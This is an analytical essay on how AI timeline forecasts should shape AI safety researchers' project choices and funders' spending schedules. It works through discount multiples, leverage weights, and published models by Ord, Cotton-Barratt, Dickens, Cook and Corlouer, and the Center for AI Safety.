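| Trained researcher | 2 years | 63% | 87% | 95% |
| Theory | 8 years | 16% | 57% | 83% |

### How much better slow work has to be

If two projects have the same leverage, the slower one has to be worth 2^(difference in lags / *M*) times as much as the quicker one to break even. The theory takes seven and a half years longer than the training method, so it has to be worth about 5.7 times as much if the median is 3 years, 1.7 times if it is 10 and 1.2 times if it is 30. The trained researcher takes eighteen months longer than the training method and has to be worth 1.4, 1.1 and 1.04 times as much for the same medians.

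These multiples never fall below 1, however distant the cut-off. Longer timelines reduce the penalty on slow work, but they do not by themselves make it better than quick work. Someone who switches from training methods to theory because her median moved from 10 years to 30 must already have thought the theory was worth at least 1.2 times as much as training methods.

The exact lags matter much less when the median is far away. Each extra year of lag raises the bar by 26% if the median is 3 years away, by 7% if it is 10 years away and by 2% if it is 30 years away.

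These multiples treat a lag as waiting time. That is fairly realistic for mentoring, because the mentor can do other things while the newcomer learns. But the theory's eight years are mostly work. In the same time, someone who finished a training method every six months would complete 16, so the theory would have to be worth 16 methods even with no deadline. With a three-year median, it would have to be worth 44, because the deadline is more likely to come before the theory is finished than before the earlier methods are. With medians of 10 and 30 years, it would have to be worth 21 and 17. In practice, the sixteenth method would probably be worth less than the first, so these figures overstate how much the theory would have to be worth.

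*Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (Lawsen, 2023) uses a Metaculus forecast to work out a similar multiple for a doctorate. Metaculus users gave a 41% chance that AGI would arrive more than six years later, and a 9% chance that it already existed. A career delayed by six years would therefore keep 41/91, or 45%, of its value, and the doctorate would be worth the delay if it made the student a bit more than twice as useful.

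Lawsen, then a careers adviser, thought that personal fit with a particular doctorate usually matters more than this factor of two. Tristan Cook replied that shorter timelines should still raise the standard of fit that a doctorate requires. They are partly talking about different quantities, because timelines set the multiple a slow project has to reach, while personal fit helps determine whether it does. If our researcher is ten times better at theory than at engineering, a multiple of 1.7 does not matter to her, and even 5.7 does not settle her choice.

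### Which median to use

The multiple depends heavily on which forecast sets the cut-off date. According to Multiplier, Greenblatt's forecast implies a 50% chance that AI research is fully automated by March 2031, just over four years after our researcher starts. With that cut-off, the theory would have to be worth about 3.5 times as much as the method, compared with about 1.6 times under Ord's 2038 median for transformative AI.

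*Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice* cites the most extreme estimate, from Jack Clark of Anthropic, who gave a 60% chance that AI research is automated by the end of 2028. If our researcher treats that as the chance over her two years, the constant hazard rate implies a median of a year and a half, and the theory has to be worth 31 times as much as the method. Forecasters Todd spoke to gave around a 10% chance that automation begins within the year. If that chance were the same every year, the median would be nearly seven years away and the multiple would be 2.2. But a single year's figure is a poor guide to the median, because somebody who gives 10% for this year may well give 30% for next year.

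The formula assumes a constant rate, which is a weakness. *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines*, a post about how a charity evaluator should discount future benefits, makes the same assumption. It starts from a 50% chance of transformative AI within 18 years and solves (1 − *x*)^18 = 0.5 to get *x* = 3.8% a year. The post calls this naive because more of the probability belongs in the later years, and it recommends tracking the chance year by year.

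Kokotajlo's March 2026 forecast implies a chance of about 11% a year during the present US presidential term, 15% during the next and 10% during the one after that. Under his full distribution, the seven-year project in the earlier example had to be worth about 2.4 times as much as the one-year project, compared with 2.8 under a constant rate with the same median. Ord's distribution differs more from a constant rate. Its 80% interval runs to 100 years, while a constant rate with a twelve-year median would end that interval at 40. Both forecasts have a longer tail than the formula, so the formula probably undervalues slow work a little.

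A planner who cannot choose between medians should average each project's chances of being in time, not the multiples. If she thinks medians of 3, 10 and 30 years are equally plausible, the average chance of being in time is 52% for the theory and 95% for the method, so the theory has to be worth 1.8 times as much. Averaging the three multiples gives 2.8, which is too high because it gives equal weight to the 5.7 from the 3-year median, where both projects are worth less.

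### If takeoff leaves more time

So far the median has referred to the cut-off date, but in a slow takeoff, research may remain useful for some time after takeoff begins. Suppose the median start of takeoff is three years away and research can still affect the outcome for two years after it starts. The training method is then certain to be in time, because it needs only six months. The theory has a 25% chance of being in time, because takeoff must start at least six years from now. The multiple falls from 5.7 to 4.0.

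Two extra years therefore help theory, but theory still has to be worth four times as much as the method. A takeoff that adds only four months, as in the earlier fast scenario, would not change the multiple. Both projects would gain 8%, because four months is less than either project's lag.

A deliberate slowdown has the same effect on the calculation if it delays the cut-off by a known amount. The extra year or two that Amodei called for would bring the multiple down to 5.0 or 4.0. The AI Futures Project wants a much longer slowdown. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that getting the risk very small requires many years of slowdown. Five extra years would bring the multiple down to 2.0, and eight would make the theory certain to arrive in time. Someone who starts a theory because she expects such a slowdown is relying mostly on political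 decisions.

### A researcher trained in two years

The formula counts a payoff on a single date, which suits a training method better than a person. A newcomer who finishes training can keep working until the cut-off, so their value depends on how many years are left before then.

If the cut-off is exactly three years away and training takes two, he does one year of research. If three years is the median and the hazard rate is constant, he has a 63% chance of finishing training before the cut-off. If he finishes, the expected time left is still 3 / ln 2, or about 4.3 years, because a constant rate makes the expected wait the same however much time has passed. His expected amount of research is therefore 0.63 × 4.3, or about 2.7 years. With a ten-year median, it is 0.87 × 14.4, or about 12.6 years.

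Most of this research happens in scenarios where the cut-off comes much later than the median. With a three-year median, he does only 0.6 of his expected 2.7 years of research before the median date and 2.2 after it. With a ten-year median, 7.2 of the 12.6 expected years come after year 10, including 3.6 after year 20.

The next table shows how much the result depends on the tail. The "evenly spread" rows have the same median as the constant rate, but the cut-off is equally likely at any time up to twice the median and cannot come later. The last column assumes he leaves the field after ten years of work.

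| Cut-off | Research years | Research years, if he leaves after ten |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 3 years away | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Evenly spread over 6 years | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Constant rate, 3-year median | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Exactly 10 years away | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Evenly spread over 20 years | 8.1 | 6.5 |
| Constant rate, 10-year median | 12.6 | 6.3 |

For the three-year median, uncertainty alone adds 0.3 years, and the tail adds the other 1.4. A planner should trust the 2.7 figure only if she thinks the cut-off has a one-in-four chance of being more than six years away and a one-in-ten chance of being more than ten. Forecasts like Ord's and Kokotajlo's have tails at least that long. For the ten-year median, the 12.6 figure assumes the newcomer stays in alignment for decades, and it falls by half if he leaves after ten years.

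The length of training matters less when the cut-off date is uncertain than when it is fixed. If he trains for three years instead of two, he does no research before a cut-off exactly three years away, but he still does an expected 2.2 years of research if three years is the median time to the cut-off.

Mentoring also takes time from the mentor's own research. With a three-year median, a researcher who spent two years entirely on her own work would expect to complete 1.6 years of it before the cut-off. The newcomer's 2.7 years are more than that, but 37% of the MATS participants surveyed in 2023–24 expected to do alignment research even without the programme. If he is typical of them, mentoring adds only 1.7 years, probably by somebody less skilled than his mentor. Mentoring would therefore not be worth all of her time, but it would easily be worth three hours a week, the average at MATS.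 With a ten-year median, it would probably be worth all of her time, because she would give up 1.9 expected years to gain 7.9.

### When leverage changes with the date

The calculations so far use the same leverage for every timeline. If leverage varies with the timeline, a planner has to work out each project's value separately for different dates.

*Aspiring AI safety researchers should argmax over AGI* suggests a procedure for choosing a plan. Newcomers write down their credence that AGI arrives in 2027, 2032 and 2042, the plan they would follow if they were certain of each date, and how much that plan would reduce the risk. They then multiply each plan's impact by their credence in its date and choose the plan with the highest score. The procedure is quick and makes people think about leverage. Taken literally, though, it ignores any value a plan would have if AGI arrived on a different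 date.

Suppose a newcomer's credences are 30%, 30% and 40%, and the numbers in the table are how much each plan would achieve.

| Plan | 2027 | 2032 | 2042 | Score for its own date | Score over all dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training method, for 2027 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Mentoring, for 2032 | 0 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 1.55 |
| Theory, for 2042 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Theory ranks first if each project counts only for the AGI date it was planned around, but last if all the dates count. Mentoring then ranks first, because it also works if AGI doesn't arrive until 2042.

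Levin does something similar with periods instead of single dates in his essay for Multiplier, the newsletter of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. He considers someone who could start a two-year master's in public policy in January 2027 or go straight into an entry-level policy job. He assumes the degree would make her 40% more effective until the end of 2036 and have no effect after that.

If transformative AI were certain to arrive at the end of 2033, she would have seven years of work without the degree or five with it. Five years at 1.4 times the impact equals seven years without the degree, so the two options are tied. Levin then replaces the single date with a distribution, which makes the degree slightly better. The difference is too small to rely on, since a constant hazard rate with the same median makes the options almost exactly equal again.

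He next replaces the arrival of transformative AI with what he calls decision importance, the share of important decisions about AI that people will make in each period. People have probably already made some of those decisions, and they will make others after AI reaches the usual milestones. In a conversation with Levin, Greenblatt endorsed roughly 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% after that. These dates are noticeably later than his dates for automation, because decisions will still matter once AI can do research.

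Finally, Levin adjusts for leverage by multiplying the importance of the period before 2029 by 3 and that of the period after 2036 by 1/3, leaving the rest unchanged. The table gives the resulting value of her work in each period. Multiplying by leverage raises the total slightly above 100, so only the comparison between the rows with and without the degree matters.

| | Before 2029 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 | After 2036 | Total |
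|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance only, no degree | 15 | 25 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Importance only, with degree | 0 | 35 | 28 | 40 | 103 |
| With leverage, no degree | 45 | 25 | 20 | 13.3 | 103.3 |
| With leverage, with degree | 0 | 35 | 28 | 13.3 | 76.3 |

The degree is ahead by 3% on importance alone but behind by 26% after the adjustment. Levin compares the situation to a fire, where it is better to arrive immediately with a weaker hose than later with a stronger one.

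The result depends mostly on the multiplier for the period before 2029. The degree loses her 15 points in that period and gains her 18 later, so a multiplier above 1.2 reverses the result. The multiplier for the period after 2036 doesn't affect the choice, because the degree makes no difference by then. To break even, the degree has to make her 33% more effective without the leverage adjustment, and twice as effective with it.

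Levin took his multiplier of 3 from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey, and says it may well be totally wrong. Taylor and MacAskill's estimates in Forethought's note are a reason to lower it, since they value the future 30–50% more highly if AI arrives around 2035 than if it arrives in 2027. Allowing for that would reduce the multiplier to between 2.0 and 2.3, still well above 1.2.

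Changes to the degree itself could matter more. Even with Levin's multipliers, a one-year degree with the same 40% boost would come out 5% ahead over the period to 2036 if 2027 and 2028 are equally important. A two-year degree would break even if she could do 60% of her normal work while studying. Lawsen makes a similar point about doctorates, which he thinks are more like an entry-level research job than more school. Levin is on a four-year leave from his own master's and says he probably won't return, though he doesn't say that nobody should take one.

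### The four projects with changing leverage

Levin's multipliers also change the comparison between theory and the training method. The table shows how many times as valuable as the training method the theory has to be in each case. The last column reverses the multipliers, for readers who agree with the pessimist in the earlier example that her work matters most if AI comes late. The Greenblatt row gives every year within a period equal weight.

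| Timeline | Same leverage at all dates | Levin's leverage | Levin's leverage reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-year median | 5.7 | 14.7 | 2.6 |
| 10-year median | 1.7 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| 30-year median | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Equal chance of each median | 1.8 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| Greenblatt's decision importance | 1.9 | 3.9 | 1.3 |

With Levin's multipliers, long timelines reduce the penalty less than before, because a method finished in 2027 can still matter in the years when leverage is highest, while a theory finished in 2035 cannot. Even with the multipliers reversed, every figure stays above 1, because the calculation assumes that a method finished early is just as useful if AI comes late.

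### Which inputs matter

That assumption is doubtful, and it affects the result more than almost anything else in the calculation. The next table changes one input at a time and keeps leverage the same at all dates.

| Change | Multiple, 3-year median | Multiple, 10-year median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7 | 1.7 |
| Method takes 43 months, like RLHF | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Theory takes five years | 2.8 | 1.4 |
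| Two extra usable years | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| A theory that is too late keeps a tenth of its value | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| Theory is half as likely to succeed as first thought | 11.3 | 3.4 |
| Method is obsolete five years after release | 3.9 | 0.5 |

Every change in the table makes a large difference when the median is three years, but most hardly matter when it is ten. With a ten-year median, our researcher should spend her time estimating how likely the theory is to succeed and how long the method will last.

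If the method becomes useless after five years, the theory is the better choice on a ten-year median even if it is worth only half as much, and on a thirty-year median even if it is worth about an eighth as much. So someone who believes that long timelines favour theory is probably also assuming that today's methods will not fit the systems of 2040, and that assumption needs its own evidence. Developers were still building on RLHF nearly a decade after the 2017 experiments, but a method tied to one company's training process might not last.

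### What is missing

The formula assigns every project zero value after the cut-off, which Lawsen thinks is very unlikely to be right. Ord's book or an unfinished theory, for example, might still have some value then. Including that value raises the estimates for slow projects most, because they are the most likely to be late.

It also treats a year of work as equally useful whenever it happens. Benjamin Todd, replying to Lawsen, objected that the field is growing quickly and that some research has to happen in sequence, so labour now could be worth several times as much as labour in ten years. He estimated a factor of 3 to 10 for work that builds the field. Lawsen answered that people working just before AGI will have a much better idea of what it will look like, and that experienced research leaders may become more effective as more newcomers need direction. Nobody has measured how far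 these effects cancel out.

The formula also leaves out the effects projects have on each other. Our researcher might mentor a newcomer who finishes her theory, or a demonstration might persuade a company to adopt her training method. Each project would then be worth more alongside the other than alone, so multiplying its own payoff, leverage and chance would understate its value.

The calculation also assumes that she will stick to her plan, but she can change it in response to news, more easily from some starting points than from others. Lawsen points out that it is easier to drop out of a doctorate than to get into one, which makes a doctorate less risky than its lag suggests. But if her timeline shortens because AGI has just arrived, it will be too late to switch, whereas if it lengthens she will have time to start something slower.

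## Spreading a field's effort over the years

Our researcher can do one project well in her two years. A funder, or anyone else who helps decide what hundreds of researchers do, can support all four kinds of project at once and change the mix later. Much of the problem is then deciding which work has to come first and which can wait.

### Ord's order of work

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord proposed leaving research on specific problems until late, because of nearsightedness, and doing some other work early, most of it indirect. (Existential risks are those that could destroy humanity or its long-term prospects.) Course setting means finding out that the field is heading the wrong way and redirecting it, which saves more effort the sooner it happens. Self-improvement means lasting gains in skill, influence or organisation. A degree, for example, benefits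 a student for more years if taken young. Growth means using labour to obtain more labour later. Ord thought an hour spent building the movement early could well produce a hundred hours of later work, because recruits find other recruits until most of the likely people have joined.

Nearsightedness is also less of a problem for money, supporters and political influence, since people can use them on whatever the last problem turns out to be. Serial depth is the exception, a reason to do some research earlier. Ord was less certain of this reason than of anything else in the essay. The business examples he knew suggested a head start of a couple of years at most, far less than the 25-year pieces of work in Soares's hypothetical case.

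Ord guessed at a tenfold penalty for early research and a tenfold bonus for early growth of the field. If both are measured against the same baseline, an hour of recruiting in 2014 was worth about a hundred hours of specific research. He expected most of the risk from AI to be at least 25 years away, so he advised the field to favour indirect work for the next decade, until about 2024.

The advice looks fairly good in hindsight. At 21% a year, the growth rate estimated earlier for technical safety organisations, a field becomes ten times larger in twelve years. That matches Ord's tenfold guess, but only if early recruiting caused the growth, and the release of ChatGPT probably caused much of it. Theory from that period has also had little effect on what developers do, as we would expect from nearsightedness. The large qualification is that Christiano and colleagues published their work on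 human preferences only three years into Ord's decade, and a field that had put off all specific research until 2024 would have missed it.

Whether the timing was right depends on when advanced AI arrives, which nobody knows yet. Ord's median estimate is now 2038, close to the 2040 he earlier took from a survey of experts. If companies instead automate AI research in 2027, the field will have had 13 years, and his advice assigned ten of them to preparation. Even on his own schedule, the decade for favouring indirect work has ended.

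In 2026 a moderator of the forum that hosts the Global Priorities Project essay asked readers whether the movement had divided its effort well. Only a few answered. One thought the movement still lacked the talent and power that big problems need, and had several times drained people and money from efforts that were growing well. Another thought people with short AI timelines had more influence on the discussion than their arguments justified.

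### Early dates or late ones

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, accepted most of Ord's argument but thought it left out a reason to do direct work soon. If AI arrives early, only the people already in the field can work on it, so each of them provides a larger share of the total work than if it arrives late, when many more people will have had the chance to contribute.

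He compared AI that arrives within 20 years ("soon") with AI that arrives 20 to 70 years away ("later"). Nobody knew how hard the safety problem was in either case, so he assumed that the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the total work. One more researcher-year adds an amount proportional to 1/*r* to that chance, where *r* is the total work the problem will ever receive. It therefore raises the chance ten times as much for a problem that gets 100 researcher-years as for one that gets 1,000.

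For direct work, the value of effort on the soon problem relative to the later one is

(*p*_soon / *p*_later) × (*n*_soon / *n*_later) × (*r*_later / *r*_soon).

Here *p* is the probability of facing the problem and *n* is how relevant present work is to it, allowing for nearsightedness. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Cotton-Barratt worked, gave him estimates with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, extra direct work on the soon problem was about three times as valuable, even though the researchers thought AI much less likely to come soon.

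His other model counts only growth. If all the work on a problem grows exponentially, adding 1% to the work done so far adds 1% to the total at every later date. The arrival date then drops out, and the ratio becomes

(*p*_soon / *p*_later) × (*h*_later / *h*_soon),

where *h* is the work already done. With a median estimate of 3 for the last term, this gives 0.66, so work on the later problem was about half again as valuable. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the models and drew a weak conclusion, that the field might be neglecting early AI. He also thought people would avoid such work for a human reason. It is hard to ask someone to spend twenty years on a project that will probably look like a waste afterwards.

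The estimates behind this varied widely. The lowest answers to each question give a ratio of about 0.1 for direct work, and the highest give about 150. The result also depends on the logarithm. If the value of extra work fell with the square root of the total instead, the factor of 10 would become 3.2 and the two problems would be almost exactly tied.

AI that arrived by 2035 would count as "soon" on his definition. Ord's current forecast makes that about as likely as arrival in the following fifty years, so the 0.22 should now be about 1. With the other medians unchanged, direct work on the soon problem becomes 15 times as valuable. The growth model is harder to update, because researchers have since done most of their work on current models. If three times as much past work now concerns the soon problem, the ratio for growth is one third, which favours the later problem. The old division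 therefore still holds under the new forecasts. Direct work should aim at early dates, and work meant to start a line of research should look for what would be needed at a later date.

### Five hundred people and two dates

Some people conclude from this that the field should do the work for short timelines now and the work for long timelines later, if AI has not arrived by then. An example from 2023 shows how strong this rule can be. A planner directs 500 people, the only ones working on the problem, and thinks AI is equally likely to arrive in 2033 or 2043. She wants the same amount of work done for each date.

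If she divides the first ten years evenly, each date gets 2,500 person-years. But if 2033 passes without AI, all 500 people spend the next ten years on 2043, which brings its total to 7,500, three times as much as 2033 got. To make the totals equal, she has to put everyone on the 2033 problem for the whole first decade.

Equal amounts of work may sound like an arbitrary aim, but Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic returns lead to the same answer. Let *s* be the share of the first decade's work that goes to the early date, and *p* the chance that AI arrives then. Measured in decades of the group's work, the early problem gets *s* and the later one gets (1 − *s*) + 1. The planner should choose *s* to maximise

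*p* × ln *s* + (1 − *p*) × ln(2 − *s*),

and the best choice is *s* = 2*p*, up to a maximum of 1. A 10% chance of the early date deserves 20% of the work now, a 30% chance deserves 60%, and anything from 50% upwards deserves all of it. A growing field makes this more extreme. If growth of 21% a year gives the second decade 6.7 times as much labour as the first, even a 13% chance of the early date deserves all the work in the first decade.

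The result would be less extreme if the dates were closer together. If the later date were 2038 instead of 2043, only five years would count toward it alone, so the planner would have to give it a quarter of the first decade to make the totals equal.

### Growth cannot be hurried

The example's weak point is its assumption that the second decade's workers will be available whatever the planner does in the first. In reality, somebody has to recruit and train them. Forethought denies that people can postpone all the work for long timelines without losing anything.

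Growth is the clearest case of something that is hard to make up later. A field that stops growing for five years and then resumes at 21% a year is 2.6 times smaller at every later date than it would have been. To fit ten years of that growth into two, it would have to grow by about 160% a year, which the shortage of mentors described earlier makes very unlikely. Ord also warned that a movement that grows too quickly might change its values or collapse. Some careers also need an early start. A person who hopes to influence national policy by starting in local office cannot begin two years before the decision.

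The example can allow for this. Suppose the planner spends a share *f* of the first decade on field-building, and each person-year of it produces *k* extra person-years in the second decade. Field-building is worthless if AI comes early, and the first decade's direct work is worthless if it comes late. She now maximises

*p* × ln(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × ln(1 + *kf*),

which gives *f* = (1 − *p*) − *p*/*k*, or zero if that is negative.

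| Chance of the early date | *k* = 1 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 73% | 78% |
| 50% | 0% | 33% | 45% |
| 80% | 0% | 0% | 12% |

If both dates are equally likely, the planner who had put everyone on the 2033 problem should now spend a third of the decade on field-building if it triples her labour, and 45% if it multiplies her labour by ten, as Ord guessed. Raising the multiplier *k* further hardly changes this share, which can never exceed 50%. How well field-building works therefore matters less than the chance that AI arrives before it pays off. A planner who is 80% sure of the early date should do almost no field-building, even if Ord's optimistic guess is right.

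The simple rule holds for research that people can do just as well later, such as fitting a method to a particular company's models, but not for recruitment or for theoretical work that has many consecutive steps. The table may overstate the case for separate field-building programmes, because direct work such as the inoculation prompting project also trains people.

### How quickly to spend money

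Money is easier to plan than labour in one way, because a funder can save it. Dickens (2021), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, built a model to test the intuition that short timelines mean spending sooner. A group of donors starts with a fixed amount of capital and decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research, investing the rest. The arrival date of AGI and the amount of research needed to make it safe are both uncertain, with long-tailed distributions. If the donors have funded enough research when AGI arrives, they gain the logarithm of their remaining capital. Otherwise, everyone dies and they gain nothing.

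The intuition held up, though the spending rates were low:

- With a median of 2050, spending peaks at about 3% of capital a year.
- With a median only ten years away, the donors spend 5% a year in the first decade and 1–2% a year after that if AGI has not come.
- With a median a century away, they spend nothing for fifty years.

These rates depend on how much the donors value money left over after AGI. In an earlier draft, where that money had no value, the donors spent much more, in some cases everything at once. The model also assumes that money turns into research instantly and at any scale. This assumption favours waiting, and it is doubtful because safety researchers are hard to hire.

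A reader asked what would happen if labour were the scarce resource. Dickens replied that capacity-building is like investing and direct research is like spending, then reran the model assuming that the field had 1% of the labour it needed, capacity-building returned 20% a year and AGI had a median date of 2050. Under those assumptions, the best plan was for everyone to build capacity until 2050 and do no direct research. This is because capacity growing at 20% a year takes 25 years to grow a hundredfold, so a field that began in 2021 would have the labour it needed in about 2046. Few people now expect to have 25 years. Dickens was also unsure whether the model handled labour correctly, since a person who does research this year can do it again next year, while money can be spent only once.

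### Research, influence and a fire alarm

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, went further and looked for the spending schedule that gives AGI the best chance of going well. Their model has one funder who controls all the money for AI risk and uses it to build up two stocks, research and influence. Research includes both technical knowledge and skilled researchers, so spending in the model covers field-building as well as direct work. Influence is the degree of control over how companies develop AGI, whether through personal contacts or law.

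With their best guesses filled in, the stocks change each year as follows, where *x* is spending on research and *y* is spending on influence:

d*R*/d*t* = *x*^0.3 − 0.03*R*

d*I*/d*t* = *y*^0.2 × *I*^0.3 × *c* − 0.25*I*

The small exponents represent diminishing returns. Spending ten times as much in a year buys only twice as much research, so a funder does better to spread spending over several years. Research loses about 3% of its value a year as methods go out of date. Influence loses value much faster, halving in under three years, because the companies a funder knows may lose their lead. Influence also gets more expensive as other people compete for it, which *c* represents.

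Research and influence together make up preparedness, *S*, in which each can partly replace the other. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve,

1 / (1 + e^(−*l*(*S* − *S*₀))),

where *l* sets how steep the curve is and *S*₀ is the preparedness that gives an even chance. The funder averages this chance over all the dates when AGI might arrive, with a discount of 2% a year for other disasters. The table gives the average share of capital that Cook and Corlouer found best for each year from 2022 to 2030.

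| Chance of success if AGI had come in 2022 | AGI median 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (easy) | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| 10% (medium) | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| 4% (hard) | 35% | 8% | 5% |

The bottom row changes most because of the S-shaped curve. If the problem is hard, a little spending barely improves the odds, so a funder with decades to spare should save until she can afford to reach the steep part of the curve. A funder with eight years has no time to save. They estimated that the community was spending at most 3% a year, and that the best schedules beat a constant 4% by 2% to 39%.

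They also modeled a fire alarm, a moment when the funder learns exactly how far away AGI is and can spend some of her remaining money. A six-month alarm that let her use a tenth of her money raised the model's measure of success by 36%, and a one-year alarm that let her use a fifth raised it by 56%. Adding the alarm also increased the best rate of spending before it went off, which they had not expected. No real event has given such a clear signal yet. METR's report on Anthropic comes closest, and Naam published his doubts in the same month.

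The range that has attracted the most attention, 5% to 35%, comes from treating each set of guesses as certain. In November 2022 Cook instead drew nearly all the inputs at random many times and looked for rates that did well on average. The best constant rate was 4–6% a year. If the funder could change the rate once, the best rates were about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. He used few samples, but these results seem a better guide for a funder who doesn't know how hard alignment is or when AGI will arrive, and they are much closer to Dickens's figures.

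An alternative model in the same paper fits the choice between direct and indirect work more closely. The community holds a stock of things that grow, such as skills, people and trust. It can "crunch" by using up some of that stock on work that helps immediately but loses about 40% of its value each year, such as putting safety ideas into current systems. In the model, the community should crunch with no more than about 3% of its capacity a year if the median forecast for AGI is 2040 or 2050, and 5–10% if it is 2030. This strongly favors indirect work, but partly because the forecast gave AGI almost no chance of arriving in the next few years. Cook and Corlouer say that any real chance of early arrival would raise the crunch rate at the start.

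### What events have overtaken

Several inputs were out of date within weeks, and others have changed since.

| Input | Value in October 2022 | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Effective altruist capital | $32.3 billion, of which Sam Bankman-Fried held $17 billion | His exchange, FTX, collapsed the next month |
| Growth of that capital | About 20% a year | About 6% a year from 2015 to 2022 without his money |
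| Metaculus median for AGI | 2040 | October 2032, as of July 2026 |
| Value of research money after a fire alarm | Very low | AI agents can do some alignment research for about $4 an hour |

Losing half the money would have lowered the measure of success by about 31%. It would also have lowered the best spending rate, because a funder with less money does better to save until it can reach the steep part of the curve. Donors' shares in AI companies may since have more than replaced the loss. The capital figure was therefore too high at first and may now be too low, so it is no longer reliable.

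The new forecasts have the opposite effect to the FTX loss. In 2022, the short case was a median of 2030, eight years away. As of January 2027, Greenblatt's median is only about four years away, shorter than any in the table. Cheap research by AI also strengthens the case for keeping some money back. Cook and Corlouer assumed that a funder could buy little useful research after the alarm. They suggested that anyone expecting capable AI tools and a slow takeoff should raise that figure, and a funder in 2027 has good reason to do so.

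Some weaknesses were there from the beginning. The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook says he spent at least five minutes on each, "sometimes no more". It leaves out research funded by others, which he and Corlouer call its biggest weakness, especially on long timelines. It also assumes that influence cannot delay AGI, so it gives no value to efforts to delay it. Both omissions are more serious now than in 2022 because of companies' own alignment work and the calls for a slowdown.

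### What it is worth to know the date

Funders could also spend money on better forecasts. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, used the same model to estimate how much that would help. He compared a short forecast (median 2027) with a medium one (median 2039). If a funder who is nearly certain of the medium forecast becomes nearly certain of the short one and adjusts her spending to match, the discounted chance of success rises by about 40% in relative terms, for example from 30% to 42%. Switching from the short forecast to the medium one raises it by about 20%, also in relative terms.

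A funder gains almost nothing from correcting her confidence in the short forecast by less than ten percentage points, and even a move from 40% to 60% makes little difference. If she gives the two forecasts equal weight, her combined forecast has a median of 2030 and a one-in-four chance that AGI comes after 2041, so her plan is already a compromise that works tolerably well under either.

Better forecasts are therefore most useful to people who are already sure of their timelines. Cook thought those convinced of short timelines had the most to gain, particularly if they were giving up training or savings to work as hard as possible now. That probably describes more people after METR's November report than it did in 2022. Cook was less confident in these figures than in the spending results and expected the real gains to be smaller. He also noted that the community was spending so little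 that pushing for more made sense on either forecast.

### Counting research years

A funder who has decided to build the field still has to choose whom to train. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023), one of a set of models built for the Center for AI Safety, measures each programme in quality-adjusted research years. Each is equal to a year of work done now by an average machine-learning scientist at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making models resist inputs designed to fool them).

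In a simple example, a programme spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates who would otherwise have done nothing relevant to safety. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, who would then work for 58 years. The programme produces 10 × 0.02 × 58 = 11.6 research years, or 58 research years per million dollars. The full model then adjusts for ability, the relevance of the research, productivity at each age and the chance of leaving AI, and it discounts research by 20% for each year it is delayed.

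| Programme | Research years per $1 million, before adjusting for age, leaving and delay | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fellowship for high-school students (Atlas) | 340 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | 1,000 | 19 |
| University student group | 2,800 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | 18,000 | 340 |

The last adjustments cut the estimates by a factor of 20 to 70. The student group's estimate fell least, because some of its members are doctoral students who already do research, and the high-school fellowship's fell most. If research loses 20% of its value with each year of delay, six years of research done eight years from now are worth about as much as one year done today.

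The discount comes mostly from growth in the field. The Center's staff thought that if people had started work on a topic such as interpretability a year earlier, it might now have 20% more researchers. Someone who thinks research will be more useful once better models exist could use a negative discount, which would make one year of research eight years from now worth more than four years today. A deadline adds to the discount. If the median deadline is ten years away, the hazard rate is about 7% a year, which raises the total discount to about 25%. A three-year median raises it to about 36%.

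The ranking of stipends against direct funding is less reliable. The model estimates that paying an established scientist for one year yields 170 research years per million dollars, which makes stipends look twice as good. One reader questioned how a single year of funding could be worth 84 research years. The model assumes the scientist is ten times as able as average, works on a topic ten times as relevant, and would otherwise have done nothing useful for safety. With average ability, the figure would be 17 research years per million dollars, and stipends would look twenty times as good. The Center's staff guessed many of the inputs after only a moment's thought, and reasonable disagreement about which topics matter could change a result a thousandfold.

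The comparison among student programmes is more reliable, because the same guesses affect all of them. The student group ranks first at very high discount rates, which short timelines would justify, and ties for last at very low ones. A funder whose median timeline shortens from ten years to three can therefore still fund some field-building, but should move the money from high-school students to people who could be doing research within a year or two.

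## When to change course, and organisations that did

A funder who now expects advanced AI sooner might move money from high-school students to people who could start research within a year. A new law, a pause in training, or evidence that AI has become better at research could also change her plans. She needs to know which news matters for which kind of work, because switching is costly and most news does not justify it.

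### Signs that should change a plan

Forecasts change often. The AI Futures Project's forecasters shortened their timelines three times in 2026, and someone who started a new project each time would have finished very little. Researchers can work out in advance how far a forecast would have to move to change their choice. Suppose our researcher thinks an eight-year theory is worth three times as much as a six-month training method if both arrive in time. With a constant hazard rate and the same leverage at all dates, the theory is the better choice as long as the median cut-off date is more than 4.7 years away. If her median moves from twelve years to eight, her choice stays the same, but if it moves from six to four, she should switch to the training method. The threshold is 7.5 years if the theory is worth only twice as much, and 3.2 years if it is worth five times as much.

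Evidence about research automation can inform AI timelines or the choice of work. METR's report on Anthropic is evidence about timelines, but its estimate was so uncertain that the report alone is a weak reason to abandon a project. A second report showing a further rise would be a much stronger reason.

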